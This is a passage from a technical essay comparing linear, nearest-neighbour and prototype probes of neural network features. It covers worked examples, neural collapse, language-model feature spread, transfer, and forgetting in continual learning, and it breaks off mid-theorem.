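where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When N is at most d + 1, this equals 2^N, so a hyperplane can reproduce every possible labelling, including one made by tossing coins. When N is 2(d + 1), it can reproduce exactly half of them. Beyond that the share drops quickly, and the drop is sharper the larger d is.

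A linear probe on ViT-B's 768 features can fit any labelling of 769 images and half of all random labellings of 1,538 images. Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore not evidence of a good encoder, and the probe must be tested on new images. ImageNet has more than a thousand times as many images as ViT-B has features, so a good linear fit there is much less likely to happen by chance.

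### Six points on which the probes disagree

The three probes give different results on a small example in which class A has points at (−4, 1), (0, 1) and (8, 1), and class B has points at (−8, −1), (0, −1) and (4, −1).

The second coordinate alone gives the class, so the linear rule "A if the second coordinate is positive" gets all six right.

The class means are (4/3, 1) and (−4/3, −1). The prototype rule chooses A when (8/3)x + 2y is positive. This sum is about −8.7 for the A point (−4, 1) and about +8.7 for the B point (4, −1), so the rule misclassifies both and gets four of the six points right.

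The nearest-neighbour probe gives each point the label of the closest of the other five. The A point (0, 1) and the B point (0, −1) are 2 apart, but each is 4 from the closest point of its own class, so both are mislabelled. The outermost points, (8, 1) and (−8, −1), are also mislabelled, because each is 8 from the closest point of its own class and about 4.5 from a point of the other class. Only (−4, 1) and (4, −1) have a nearest neighbour of their own class, so the score is two of six.

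If we divide the first coordinate by 10, points of the same class are at most 1.2 apart, and points of different classes are at least 2 apart.

| Correct out of six | Original points | First coordinate divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 6 | 6 |
| Prototypes | 4 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2 | 6 |

The CDNV falls from 2.24 to 0.06 because the distances have changed. The points still carry the same information, since multiplying by 10 restores the original points.

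A second example favours k-NN. Four tight, equal clusters sit at the corners of a square, with class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern. k-NN classifies every point correctly as long as k is smaller than the number of points in a cluster. A linear rule gets at most three of the four clusters right. If it labelled both A clusters correctly, the midpoint between them would also be on the A side. That point is also the midpoint between the B clusters, so at least one B cluster would be labelled A. Cover's formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16 for four points in a plane, and the other two here are this pattern and the same pattern with the classes swapped.

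A prototype probe can't separate the classes here, because both class means are at the origin. A linear probe trained by logistic regression also fails, even though some linear rules classify three clusters correctly. When the classes are equally common, the gradient of the cross-entropy at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, which is zero. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe gives both classes a probability of one half everywhere.

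An encoder could fix this by adding a feature, the product of the two coordinates. This product is 1 for every A centre and −1 for every B centre, and all three probes succeed with it.

### Stretching the features

In the six-point example, dividing a coordinate by 10 did not change the linear rule's accuracy because the rule could multiply the matching weight by 10. The same argument covers any invertible matrix M. If the new features are Mh(x), a classifier with weights WM⁻¹ produces the same scores as weights W did on h(x). k-NN and prototypes have no weights that could undo M, so their accuracy can change.

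| Change to the features | k-NN (plain vote) and prototypes | Linear probe, no penalty | Linear probe with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same predictions | Same | Same |
| Adding one vector to all of them | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all of them by one number | Same | Same | Can change |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Can change | Same | Can change |

The table assumes Euclidean distance and a linear probe whose penalty excludes the offset b. With cosine similarity, adding the same vector to every feature vector can change the k-NN and prototype predictions, because it shifts them relative to the origin, from which angles are measured.

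The same goes for the network's own head. Multiplying the last features by M and the head's weights by M⁻¹ would leave the network's outputs unchanged, but its k-NN accuracy could rise or fall. So a gap between k-NN and linear accuracy may only mean that the features are stretched in an unhelpful direction. This is a much smaller defect than missing information, and rescaling or whitening can often repair it.

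Regularisation makes the linear probe sensitive to the scale of each coordinate. If a coordinate shrinks tenfold, its weight must grow tenfold to keep the same predictions, which makes that weight's contribution to the penalty λ‖W‖² a hundred times larger. The fitted probe may then have a smaller weight and different predictions. On the six original points, logistic regression gets all six right with λ = 0.1 but only four with λ = 2. It makes the same two mistakes as the prototype probe because a heavy penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where they point along the difference between the class means. A strongly regularised linear probe therefore behaves much like a prototype probe. After the division by 10, logistic regression gets all six points right at any λ.

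Something similar may have distorted a real comparison. Earlier researchers had fitted linear support vector machines (SVMs), a regularised kind of linear classifier, and concluded that self-supervised features work poorly on fine-grained datasets, such as models of aircraft or species of bird. In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) used a linear probe that first standardises the features, and three of their six self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one on aircraft, cars and flowers. They suggest that the SVMs were poorly suited to the distribution of self-supervised features. They didn't test this by changing the readout alone, but we would expect it from the table above.

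### How large are the disagreements in practice?

The clearest case of k-NN beating a linear classifier comes from Wu and colleagues. Their method trains directly on distances between images, and on CIFAR-10 the full version scored 80.8% with k-NN and 75.4% with a linear SVM. They also trained versions that need less compute because they compare each image with a random sample of the others instead of all of them.

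| Training version | k-NN | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| All other images | 80.8 | 75.4 |
| Sample of 4,096 | 80.4 | 70.2 |
| Sample of 512 | 78.4 | 64.3 |
| Sample of 10 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Sample of 1 | 42.5 | 44.3 |

Going from the full method to a sample of 512 lowers the k-NN score by only 2.4 points but the SVM score by 11.1. The features probably form neighbourhoods of a single class that flat boundaries can't separate well, as in the XOR pattern. Scale may also contribute, since each vector has length 1 spread over 128 entries, and an SVM needs large weights to use such small numbers.

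In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, by contrast, the linear classifier beat k-NN by 7.5 points. But the linear classifier used features from a wider intermediate layer, while k-NN used the 128 output features, so the gap may come from the features as well as the probe.

*Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2022) best illustrates how stretching affects the probes. Its method describes each small image patch by its resemblance to a dictionary of 8,192 sample patches, without using a deep network. It then compresses that description into a chosen number of directions, starting with those that vary least between patches of the same image. The paper evaluates the method on CIFAR-10.

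| Directions kept | 50 | 350 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 74.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Linear probe | 69.0 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |

k-NN peaks at 500 directions and then loses more than 4 points. The linear probe peaks at 3,200 and loses only 0.6. The method scales all directions to the same variance, so each one counts equally towards the distance between two patches, however little it reveals about the class. A linear probe can give the less useful directions small weights, but k-NN has to take them as they come. With few directions k-NN is ahead, and with many the linear probe is, so someone comparing a 50-direction encoder with an 8,192-direction one would call them almost equal by k-NN and 11 points apart by linear probe.

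For self-supervised networks on ImageNet, the linear probe usually scores higher than the nearest-neighbour probe, and the gap depends on the training method. Ferreira, Rapant and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Random Augmentations*, trained networks with several methods for 100 passes and averaged the results over three runs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives scores for SimDINO, a simplified version of DINO, after the same number of passes. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, compared the two probes on encoders trained with and without labels.

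| Encoder | Reported by | k-NN | Linear | Linear minus k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | Ferreira and colleagues | 57.47 | 68.20 | 10.73 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | Ferreira and colleagues | 52.83 | 63.37 | 10.54 |
| iBOT, ViT-S | Ferreira and colleagues | 62.93 | 69.55 | 6.62 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | Ferreira and colleagues | 66.28 | 71.93 | 5.65 |
| DINO, ViT-S | Ferreira and colleagues | 68.80 | 73.52 | 4.72 |
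| SimDINO, ViT-L | *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* | 75.6 | 77.4 | 1.8 |
| Labels, ResNet-50 | Jia and colleagues | 72.65 | 76.01 | 3.36 |
| Labels, ViT-B | Jia and colleagues | 77.27 | 75.70 | −1.57 |

The gap is almost 11 points for SimSiam and under 6 for DINO, although both used a ResNet-50 and the same number of training passes. Architecture matters less than method here, since switching DINO to a vision transformer narrows its gap by only a point. Longer training also narrows some gaps, to 9 points for SimSiam and 3 for DINO's transformer after 300 passes.

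k-NN beats the linear probe in the supervised transformer's row. Jia and colleagues also found k-NN ahead by about a point for a larger transformer. They took both linear scores from elsewhere rather than running the probes themselves, so differences in evaluation could explain such small leads. For all seven self-supervised encoders they tested, the linear probe led by 4 to 6 points.

k-NN and linear probes can differ widely in accuracy and still rank encoders the same way. They put Ferreira and colleagues' five encoders in the same order, and with normalised features they rank encoders almost identically. They are more likely to disagree when encoders have similar accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues proposed training on the hardest pairs of crops from each image. For iBOT at 100 passes, this raised linear accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered k-NN accuracy by 0.2 points.

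Direct comparisons with prototypes are scarcer, but Gwilliam and Shrivastava's k-means results are a rough substitute. K-means divides features into compact clusters without labels, and they matched 1,000 clusters to the 1,000 ImageNet classes to maximise the score. With a ResNet-50 trained on labels, k-means scored 58.9% and k-NN 73.4%. With SwAV, a self-supervised method, k-means scored only 28.7% and k-NN 61.1%. Prototypes would score higher than k-means because they use labels to place the means, so these figures exaggerate the problem. Still, they suggest that classes in self-supervised features are far from forming one compact cluster each. Allowing 3,000 clusters raised SwAV's score to 37.9%, as expected if many classes form several clusters.

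The ranking changed too. Among the six self-supervised encoders, MoCo came first by k-means and fourth by k-NN.

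## Why does a trained classifier often agree with its simple readouts?

k-NN and linear probes came closer together on the two encoders trained with labels than on most of the self-supervised ones. The head of a network trained with labels also often makes the same predictions as a nearest-class-mean rule. Long training on labels tends to move the features into an arrangement on which all these classifiers agree.

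After a network has learned to classify every training image correctly, it still gives the correct class a probability slightly below 1, so the cross-entropy stays above zero and the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this terminal phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They found that the last-layer features settle into a simple, symmetric pattern, a process they named neural collapse.

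### The four properties

The training set has C classes with equally many examples in each. The mean of the training features is μ_c for class c and μ_G for all classes together, and the centred class mean is v_c = μ_c − μ_G. The vectors v_c are the columns of the matrix M. Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G.

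| Property | What happens as training continues | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Training features shrink onto their class means | tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C → 0 |
| NC2 | Centred means become equally long and equally spaced | ‖v_c‖ − ‖v_c′‖ → 0 and cos(v_c, v_c′) → −1/(C−1) |
| NC3 | The head's weights line up with the centred means | W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4 | The head chooses the class with the nearest mean | argmax (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin ‖h − μ_c‖ |

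The † in NC1 marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which the class means differ. NC1 therefore measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them along those directions only. With ten classes there are at most nine such directions, even if h(x) has 512 entries.

The pattern in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame: an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the centred means are almost at right angles. The value −1/(C−1) follows from the centring. The v_c sum to zero, so if they all have length r and meet at the same angle θ,

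0 = ‖Σ v_c‖² = Cr² + C(C−1)r² cos θ

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that for C centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/(C−1), whatever the individual angles. An average near that value is therefore no evidence of a simplex. The original evidence still holds because Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the cosines varied across pairs of classes, and found that this variation fell towards zero.

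This pattern would suit a classifier. If no class mean can be longer than 1 and the features carry a little Gaussian noise, equal in every direction, nearly all errors come from the closest pair of means. With C classes, a simplex puts every pair at a squared distance of 2C/(C−1), and no other layout keeps its closest pair that far apart. Papyan and colleagues prove that the simplex is the best design under these assumptions, but they don't prove that gradient descent must find it.

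NC2 also requires enough feature dimensions. C equally spaced class means span C − 1 dimensions, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but a ViT-B has only 768, so a ViT-B trained on ImageNet can only approximate NC2.

### From aligned weights to the nearest mean

The agreement between the head and the prototype probe takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the head's weights are proportional to the centred means, w_c = αv_c with α > 0, and its offsets are

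b_c = −α v_c·μ_G + constant

with the same constant for every class. The score of class c is then

w_c·h + b_c = α v_c·(h − μ_G) + constant

The prototype probe's squared distance, expanded as before but around μ_G, is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2v_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖v_c‖²

The first term again drops out of the comparison, and so does the last if the centred means have equal length. The class with the nearest mean is then the one with the largest v_c·(h − μ_G), which is also the class with the highest score.

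This argument holds for any h, whether it comes from a training image, a test image or random noise. The head and the prototype probe can therefore agree on every test image even if the test features are widely scattered. Their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy either, because a network that had memorised random labels could meet all the conditions, and its head and prototypes would then make the same useless predictions.

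The head and the prototype probe can disagree when the centred class means have unequal lengths, because the head favours classes whose means lie further from the centre, unless its offsets compensate. Suppose three classes have centred means (1, 0), (0, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2), and a test point has h − μ_G = (0.9, 0.8). With α = 1 and the constant at zero, the head's scores are 0.9, 0.96 and −1.86, so it picks the second class. The squared distances to the means are 0.65, 0.97 and 7.61, so the prototype probe picks the first.

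Why would the weights line up with the means in the first place? Papyan and colleagues prove that NC1 and NC2 force them to if the head minimises squared error. For fixed features, the best such head has

W = MᵀΣ_T†/C

where Σ_T is the covariance of all the features around μ_G. Once the spread within classes has gone, Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/C, and so W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)†. A simplex spreads equally in every direction it occupies, so the factor (MMᵀ)† merely rescales M, and W = αMᵀ. The offsets come out as 1/C − αv_c·μ_G, just as the derivation requires. The factor Σ_T† does much the same job as the whitening in LDA, and on collapsed features whitening has nothing left to correct.

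Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy instead. For these, the proof relies on a known result that gradient descent on linearly separable features approaches the classifier with the widest margin. That classifier has no offsets, so the condition on b_c needs separate evidence. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a series of classification networks and found that the offsets have a negligible effect in the collapsed state. If the offsets are all equal, the derivation also requires v_c·μ_G to be the same for every class. Since the v_c sum to zero, that common value must be zero, so the global mean must be perpendicular to every centred class mean.

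### Counting the disagreements

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual images, so measuring agreement requires counting the images they label differently. Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. At intervals they classified each test image twice, once with the network's head and once by the nearest training-class mean. The share of images on which the two disagreed fell towards zero as training went on. They report curves rather than final percentages, so the result supports the trend better than any exact level of agreement.

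The study trained 480 models, but most were trained to search over learning rates. For each of the 21 pairs of dataset and architecture, it reports results from the model with the lowest final test error. Each dataset had the same number of examples in every class, and the networks trained without random crops or flips.

Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 cases and fell in the other three, so further training can bring a head closer to its prototypes while making both less accurate. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet on ImageNet, and from 77.2% to 76.6% for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes).

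The best evidence for the linear probe comes from networks trained on squared error. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found the same four properties on five datasets. They also separated the loss that the best possible head would have on the current features from the extra loss caused by using the actual head instead. This extra loss became negligible early in training and stayed so. The head in these networks is therefore almost identical to a new linear probe fitted to the same training features with the same loss and penalty. The spread within classes shrank but never reached zero, so the head came close to the best linear readout well before collapse was complete.

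### Nearest neighbours

The k-NN probe agrees with the other two for a different reason, and it does need the training features to collapse. Suppose the training features of each class lie within r of their mean. Take a test point at distance D_a from the nearest mean and D_b from the second nearest. Every training example of class a is at most D_a + r away, and every example of any other class is at least D_b − r away. So if

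D_b − D_a > 2r

all the examples of class a are closer than any others, and k-NN gives the same answer as the prototype probe as long as k is no larger than the class. They can disagree only on test points that are almost equally far from two means, and this zone narrows as r shrinks. Again, the test features may lie anywhere.

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared the head's output with the neighbours' labels in more detail. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, measured the chi-square distance between the head's ten class probabilities and the shares of the ten labels among the nearest training images in feature space. The median distance was 0.143, where 0 would mean that the two were identical, and the example pairs they show at about that distance look much alike. But the comparison favours agreement,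 because for each image they chose the number of neighbours between 10 and 300 that gave the closest match.

Their experiments with wrong labels give stronger evidence. When they replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, a typical neighbourhood should have contained 73% correct labels and 3% of each other class. The head's probabilities were close to those shares. The network could tolerate a lot of this noise because the correct label was still the most common one nearby. On MNIST, making 20% of the labels wrong at random barely affected accuracy. When they gave whole clusters of similar digits the same wrong label, the same error rate cut accuracy to about 80%. A k-NN vote fails in the same way because all the neighbours in such a cluster have the same wrong label.

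Cross-entropy favours any classifier whose probabilities match how often each label occurs among similar inputs, so two good classifiers trained on the same noisy labels should give similar probabilities. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the network works by comparing an image with its neighbours. Collapse can't be the whole explanation either, because Drory and colleagues stopped training early to keep the networks from memorising the wrong labels.

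Some training methods optimise directly for tight classes. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the features of same-label images and pushes the others apart, without training a classification head. In *SINCERE*, Feeney and Hughes (2023) compared SupCon, the best-known method of this kind, with their revision of it, using ResNet-50 encoders.

| Training loss and dataset | Linear probe | k-NN, k = 1 | k-NN, k = 5 |
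|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, CIFAR-10 | 95.78 | 95.53 | 95.57 |
| SINCERE, CIFAR-10 | 95.93 | 95.88 | 95.91 |
| SupCon, CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 76.54 | 76.31 |
| SINCERE, CIFAR-100 | 75.86 | 76.23 | 76.13 |

The linear and k-NN scores are always within 0.6 points of each other, compared with gaps of 2 to 11 points for the self-supervised encoders in the previous section. Part of this difference may be because CIFAR is easier than ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the median cosine similarity to the nearest training image of the right class exceeded the median similarity to the nearest image of a wrong class by 0.27 under SupCon and 0.85 under SINCERE. Accuracy hardly differed between the two losses, since a k-NN vote depends mainly on which training images are nearest, not on how much farther away the others are.

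### Not every training run collapses

The early studies used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, varied the optimiser, the learning rate, the momentum and the weight decay over more than 3,900 runs on small image datasets. Without weight decay, they saw no collapse in training of a practical length. The way of applying it mattered too. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling each weight's step, while its popular variant AdamW shrinks the weights separately. Adam produced collapse and AdamW did not. These are the final values for a small ResNet on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where lower means closer to collapse:

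| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

All three networks had almost no training errors. Another pair of runs, which differed only in momentum, ended with nearly identical training loss but different degrees of collapse. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the head and the prototypes agree.

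Part of the AdamW result may not matter for probes, though. Zhao and colleagues base their proofs on the sum of the head's weight vectors, Σ w_c, which must go to zero if NC2 and NC3 hold. The class probabilities always add up to 1, so the cross-entropy gradients for the w_c cancel out, and under plain gradient descent only weight decay can change the sum. With AdamW the sum grew instead. But adding the same vector to every w_c changes all the class scores by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. A head can therefore have a nonzero sum, and score badly on NC3 because of it, while still choosing the nearest mean. The higher values of NC1 and NC2 are more likely to matter, because they describe the features themselves. Counting how often the AdamW heads disagree with their prototypes would show how much of the difference matters.

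The pattern can also break when some classes have far more examples than others, because the derivation needs centred means of equal length and nothing guarantees this when classes are so unequal. Abrahao's analysis of language models gives an example, in which the vocabulary is grouped into categories. Weight decay penalises each word's weight vector separately, so it penalises a category more heavily the more distinct words it contains. With two categories, the best solution has means of unequal length, ordered by the number of distinct words. In all 14 models he tested, the larger categories had shorter centred means.

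### Why language models keep their spread

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. Abrahao split the feature variance of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into three parts. The spread between contexts that share the same next token, which would be zero in a fully collapsed network, made up 79–91% of the total in all but one model, where it was 69%. Excluding that model, differences between tokens of the same category made up 4–13%, and differences between ten broad categories made up 4–12%.

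One explanation is that the models have not trained for long enough. Language models often see each text about once, so they never fit all their training labels. But evidence from the Pythia models suggests that this is not the full explanation. The share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, while the predictions kept improving. It later recovered partly in four of the six model sizes. If the models only needed more training, we would expect them to move steadily towards collapse.

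Abrahao's own explanation is that the task rules out collapse. A photograph of a leopard has one correct label, but many words can follow the same text. Suppose "coffee" follows both "She ordered a cup of" and "The country's main export is". The first context could also be followed by "tea", and the second by "copper". If the features of both contexts shrank to a single point for "coffee", the model would have to give them identical probabilities for every other word. The spread within a class therefore holds information that the head needs. For two-word categories, Abrahao proves a lower limit on that spread, which grows with how much the context reveals about the choice of word.

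There is also a simpler geometric obstacle. The larger of Abrahao's two samples covers 26,413 of GPT-2 Small's tokens, and that many means can't be equally spaced in the model's 768-dimensional feature space.

None of this measures how often a language model's head disagrees with a nearest-mean rule, and much of the spread could lie in directions that don't affect the choice of token. But language models don't meet the conditions that guarantee agreement in image classifiers, so agreement can't be assumed.

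### Does collapse help with new images and new classes?

Papyan and colleagues linked neural collapse to better generalisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that the evidence for collapse came from training images. They trained networks on five small image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, and measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. This relative spread became very small on most of the training sets but stayed well above zero on every test set.

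They argue that full collapse on test data is too much to expect. It would have to happen at any training set size, so a network trained on ten images would sort all new images into the correct clusters. They also define a weaker form, in which each test image may land on any of the C points, including a wrong one, but this didn't happen either. So the head and the prototype probe can agree on test images, as the derivation allows, while the test features remain spread out.

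Their second objection concerns transfer, meaning the use of an encoder for a new task. For example, a network might be trained on ten kinds of image merged into two classes of five, and map every image to one of two points. If the encoder is then frozen and used to distinguish the original ten kinds, no classifier or probe can give more than two different answers, because the features only record which of the two points an image was mapped to. It can be right for at most two of the ten kinds, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

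Real networks don't reach that extreme, so Hui and colleagues ran a milder version. They trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell animals from vehicles, saving copies during training. Then they fine-tuned each copy to classify the individual digits or the eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The more collapsed a copy was, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning. This is limited evidence about probes, because the experiment fine-tuned all the weights and left out linear probes, which did much worse. The more collapsed copies had also generally trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

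Galanti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that collapse explains why encoders transfer well from a few examples. With enough training images per class, the class means and variances on the training set should be close to those on new images. If the CDNV (the spread within two classes relative to the gap between them) is small on the training set, it should therefore also be small on new images. They then treat the training classes as random draws from a larger population, so if the CDNV is small for many training classes, it should also be small for new ones. This guarantee improves roughly with the square root of the number of training classes. In their experiments, the CDNV fell on new images and new classes during training, though on three of the four datasets it stayed much larger for new classes than for the training classes.

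The two sets of measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Hui and colleagues define collapse as the spread going to zero at a fixed number of training images, while Galanti and colleagues count a substantial fall as collapse. The spread can fall substantially without reaching zero, so both findings can be true of the same network. Hui and colleagues also found that larger training sets reduced the spread on test images, as the first step of Galanti and colleagues' argument predicts.

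The number of classes matters more. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, the encoders trained on the fewest classes did worst on new ones, yet they tended to have the tightest clusters on their own classes, because the task was easy. Collapse on the training classes was thus a poor guide to transfer in these experiments, and a network trained on only two classes is about the worst case. The kind of new task also matters. A network trained on sixty classes can reuse the differences it had to learn when it separates two new classes of a similar kind, but a network trained with cats and horses both labelled "animal" has been trained to ignore the differences needed to tell them apart.

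A finer measure of collapse removes most of the remaining conflict. The bound on the prototype error in the previous section began with the variance along the line between two class means, and only its last step replaced this with the variance in all directions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the first version. Their directional CDNV is

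Ṽ = uᵀΣ_c u / ‖μ_a − μ_b‖²

where u is the unit vector along that line and Σ_c is the covariance of one of the two classes. Across many self-supervised encoders, Ṽ fell sharply during training while the ordinary CDNV could stay large. The features had become tight in the directions that separate the classes and remained spread out in the others. The limits on few-shot error that Luthra and colleagues derive from Ṽ followed the measured errors closely.

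They also prove that if Ṽ is small for two independent ways of dividing the images into equal halves, the directions along which the halves separate must be nearly at right angles. One encoder can therefore serve several tasks, each along its own direction. In the thought experiment, features that were tightly clustered within each class along the line from animals to objects could still separate cats from horses along another line. Transfer fails there because the features lose their spread in every direction, which good prototype accuracy on the original two classes does not require.

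## When does a probe score higher than the network's own output layer?

A linear probe on the final features has the same form as the network's output layer, so if the probe scores ten or twenty percentage points higher, the two were trained on different data or features. Usually the output layer was trained on data unlike the test set, on classes of very unequal size, or on features that later training has changed. The features still separate the classes, but the output layer's boundaries are in the wrong place.

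The gradient of the cross-entropy explains much of this. For a training example with features h and label y, gradient descent changes the weight vector of class c by

η (1[y = c] − p_c) h

where η is the learning rate, p_c is the probability that the head gives to class c, and 1[y = c] is 1 if c is the correct label and 0 otherwise. Each example pushes its own class's weights towards h and every other class's weights away from it. In many networks the last features can't be negative, so no two feature vectors have a negative dot product. If the features stay fixed, the scores of a class with no training examples can then only fall or stay level, on every input, including images of that class. Its accuracy can drop to zero without any damage to the features.

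### Shuffled features

A network might have two features, one large for cats and the other large for dogs, and an output layer that picks the class with the larger feature. If further training swaps the two features but leaves the output layer unchanged, the output layer labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, while a new probe still gets everything right.

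The same is true of any reordering, because a linear probe's weights can undo any invertible change to the features. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use this example to argue that a network's output layer can become less accurate without the network losing knowledge.

Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, give a more general version. Suppose some matrix A recovers the old features from the new ones, h_old = A h_new. Any boundary that worked before, with weights w, still works with weights Aᵀw, because

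wᵀh_old = wᵀA h_new = (Aᵀw)ᵀh_new

A doesn't have to be invertible, so the new features can also contain directions that the old ones lacked, and these can help represent new classes. Gu and colleagues used this idea to design a training penalty that keeps the old features linearly recoverable. It raised accuracy by up to 6–8% on split versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Training on one task after another

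In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and loses most or all access to the data from earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks usually drops sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained a ResNet on them in sequence, with a separate output head for each task. Training on the second task changed the shared features but not the first head. That head's accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of a linear probe, retrained on the first task's images after each task, fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%.

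Earlier researchers compared the last features of the same kind of network before and after the second task using CKA, a similarity score that ignores shuffles, rotations and overall scaling. The score was 0.22, where 1 means a perfect match, so the features had changed in more than their order. A new linear readout could still make up for most of the change.

The gap was larger on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes. These are accuracies on the first task, where guessing would score 10%:

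| Network | Head after task 1 | Head after task 10 | Probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.9 | 19.8 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-18, replaying 20 old images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Judged by the head, widening the network does almost nothing for forgetting. Judged by the probe, it is worth nearly 6 points.

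### Did the features remember anything?

It is tempting to read the probe's 64.8% as knowledge that the network kept from the first task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe may do well on a task the network has never seen, because features learned elsewhere are useful for it too. They propose dividing what the network lost by what it had gained:

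relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a probe scores 60% before training on a task, 75% just after it and 61% at the end. It has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained, so its relative forgetting is 93%. If the output head goes from 20% to 75% and back to 25%, it has lost 50 of its 55 points, or 91%. The head's absolute loss is about 3.6 times the probe's, but their relative losses are about the same. Hess and colleagues found this pattern on a sequence of 19 small image tasks. Except on the first few, the features lost nearly everything they had gained, as the heads did.

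For the early tasks, they then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after training on the first task, a probe on the original network scored 23.4 points higher on that task than a probe on a network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had fallen to 0.1 points. Across the nine tasks they report, the advantage started between 12 and 23 points and ended between 0.1 and 2.3.

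I find this convincing, and it changes what the probe gap means in continual learning. Davari and colleagues' results are still valid, and the features do contain class information that the head doesn't use. But most of that information may have come from the other tasks, so a high probe score on an old task isn't evidence that the network has retained what it learned from that task. Davari and colleagues also mostly followed the first task, where features look most robust.

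Forgetting features also lowers probe accuracy on tasks outside the training sequence. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and joined the features of all the copies, so that no features were lost. On a task outside the sequence, a linear probe on the joined features scored 36.5 points higher than one on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points higher for a probe on a single network trained in the ordinary way. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, split datasets at random into four equal parts, so that no part introduced anything new, and found that training on all the data together still produced better probe scores than the saved copies.

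### Why small replay buffers leave the head behind

The usual defence against forgetting is replay, which stores some old examples in a buffer and mixes them into later training. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, studied how large the buffer must be. They call the loss of head accuracy on an old task shallow forgetting, and the loss of linear-probe accuracy deep forgetting. On CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a dataset of bird species, a small buffer prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting decreased slowly as the buffer grew. The gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data, though the gap was much smaller when each task had its own head.

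They explain the features' half of this with a theorem about training that continues indefinitely. It concerns the ratio

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (Var₁ + Var₂)

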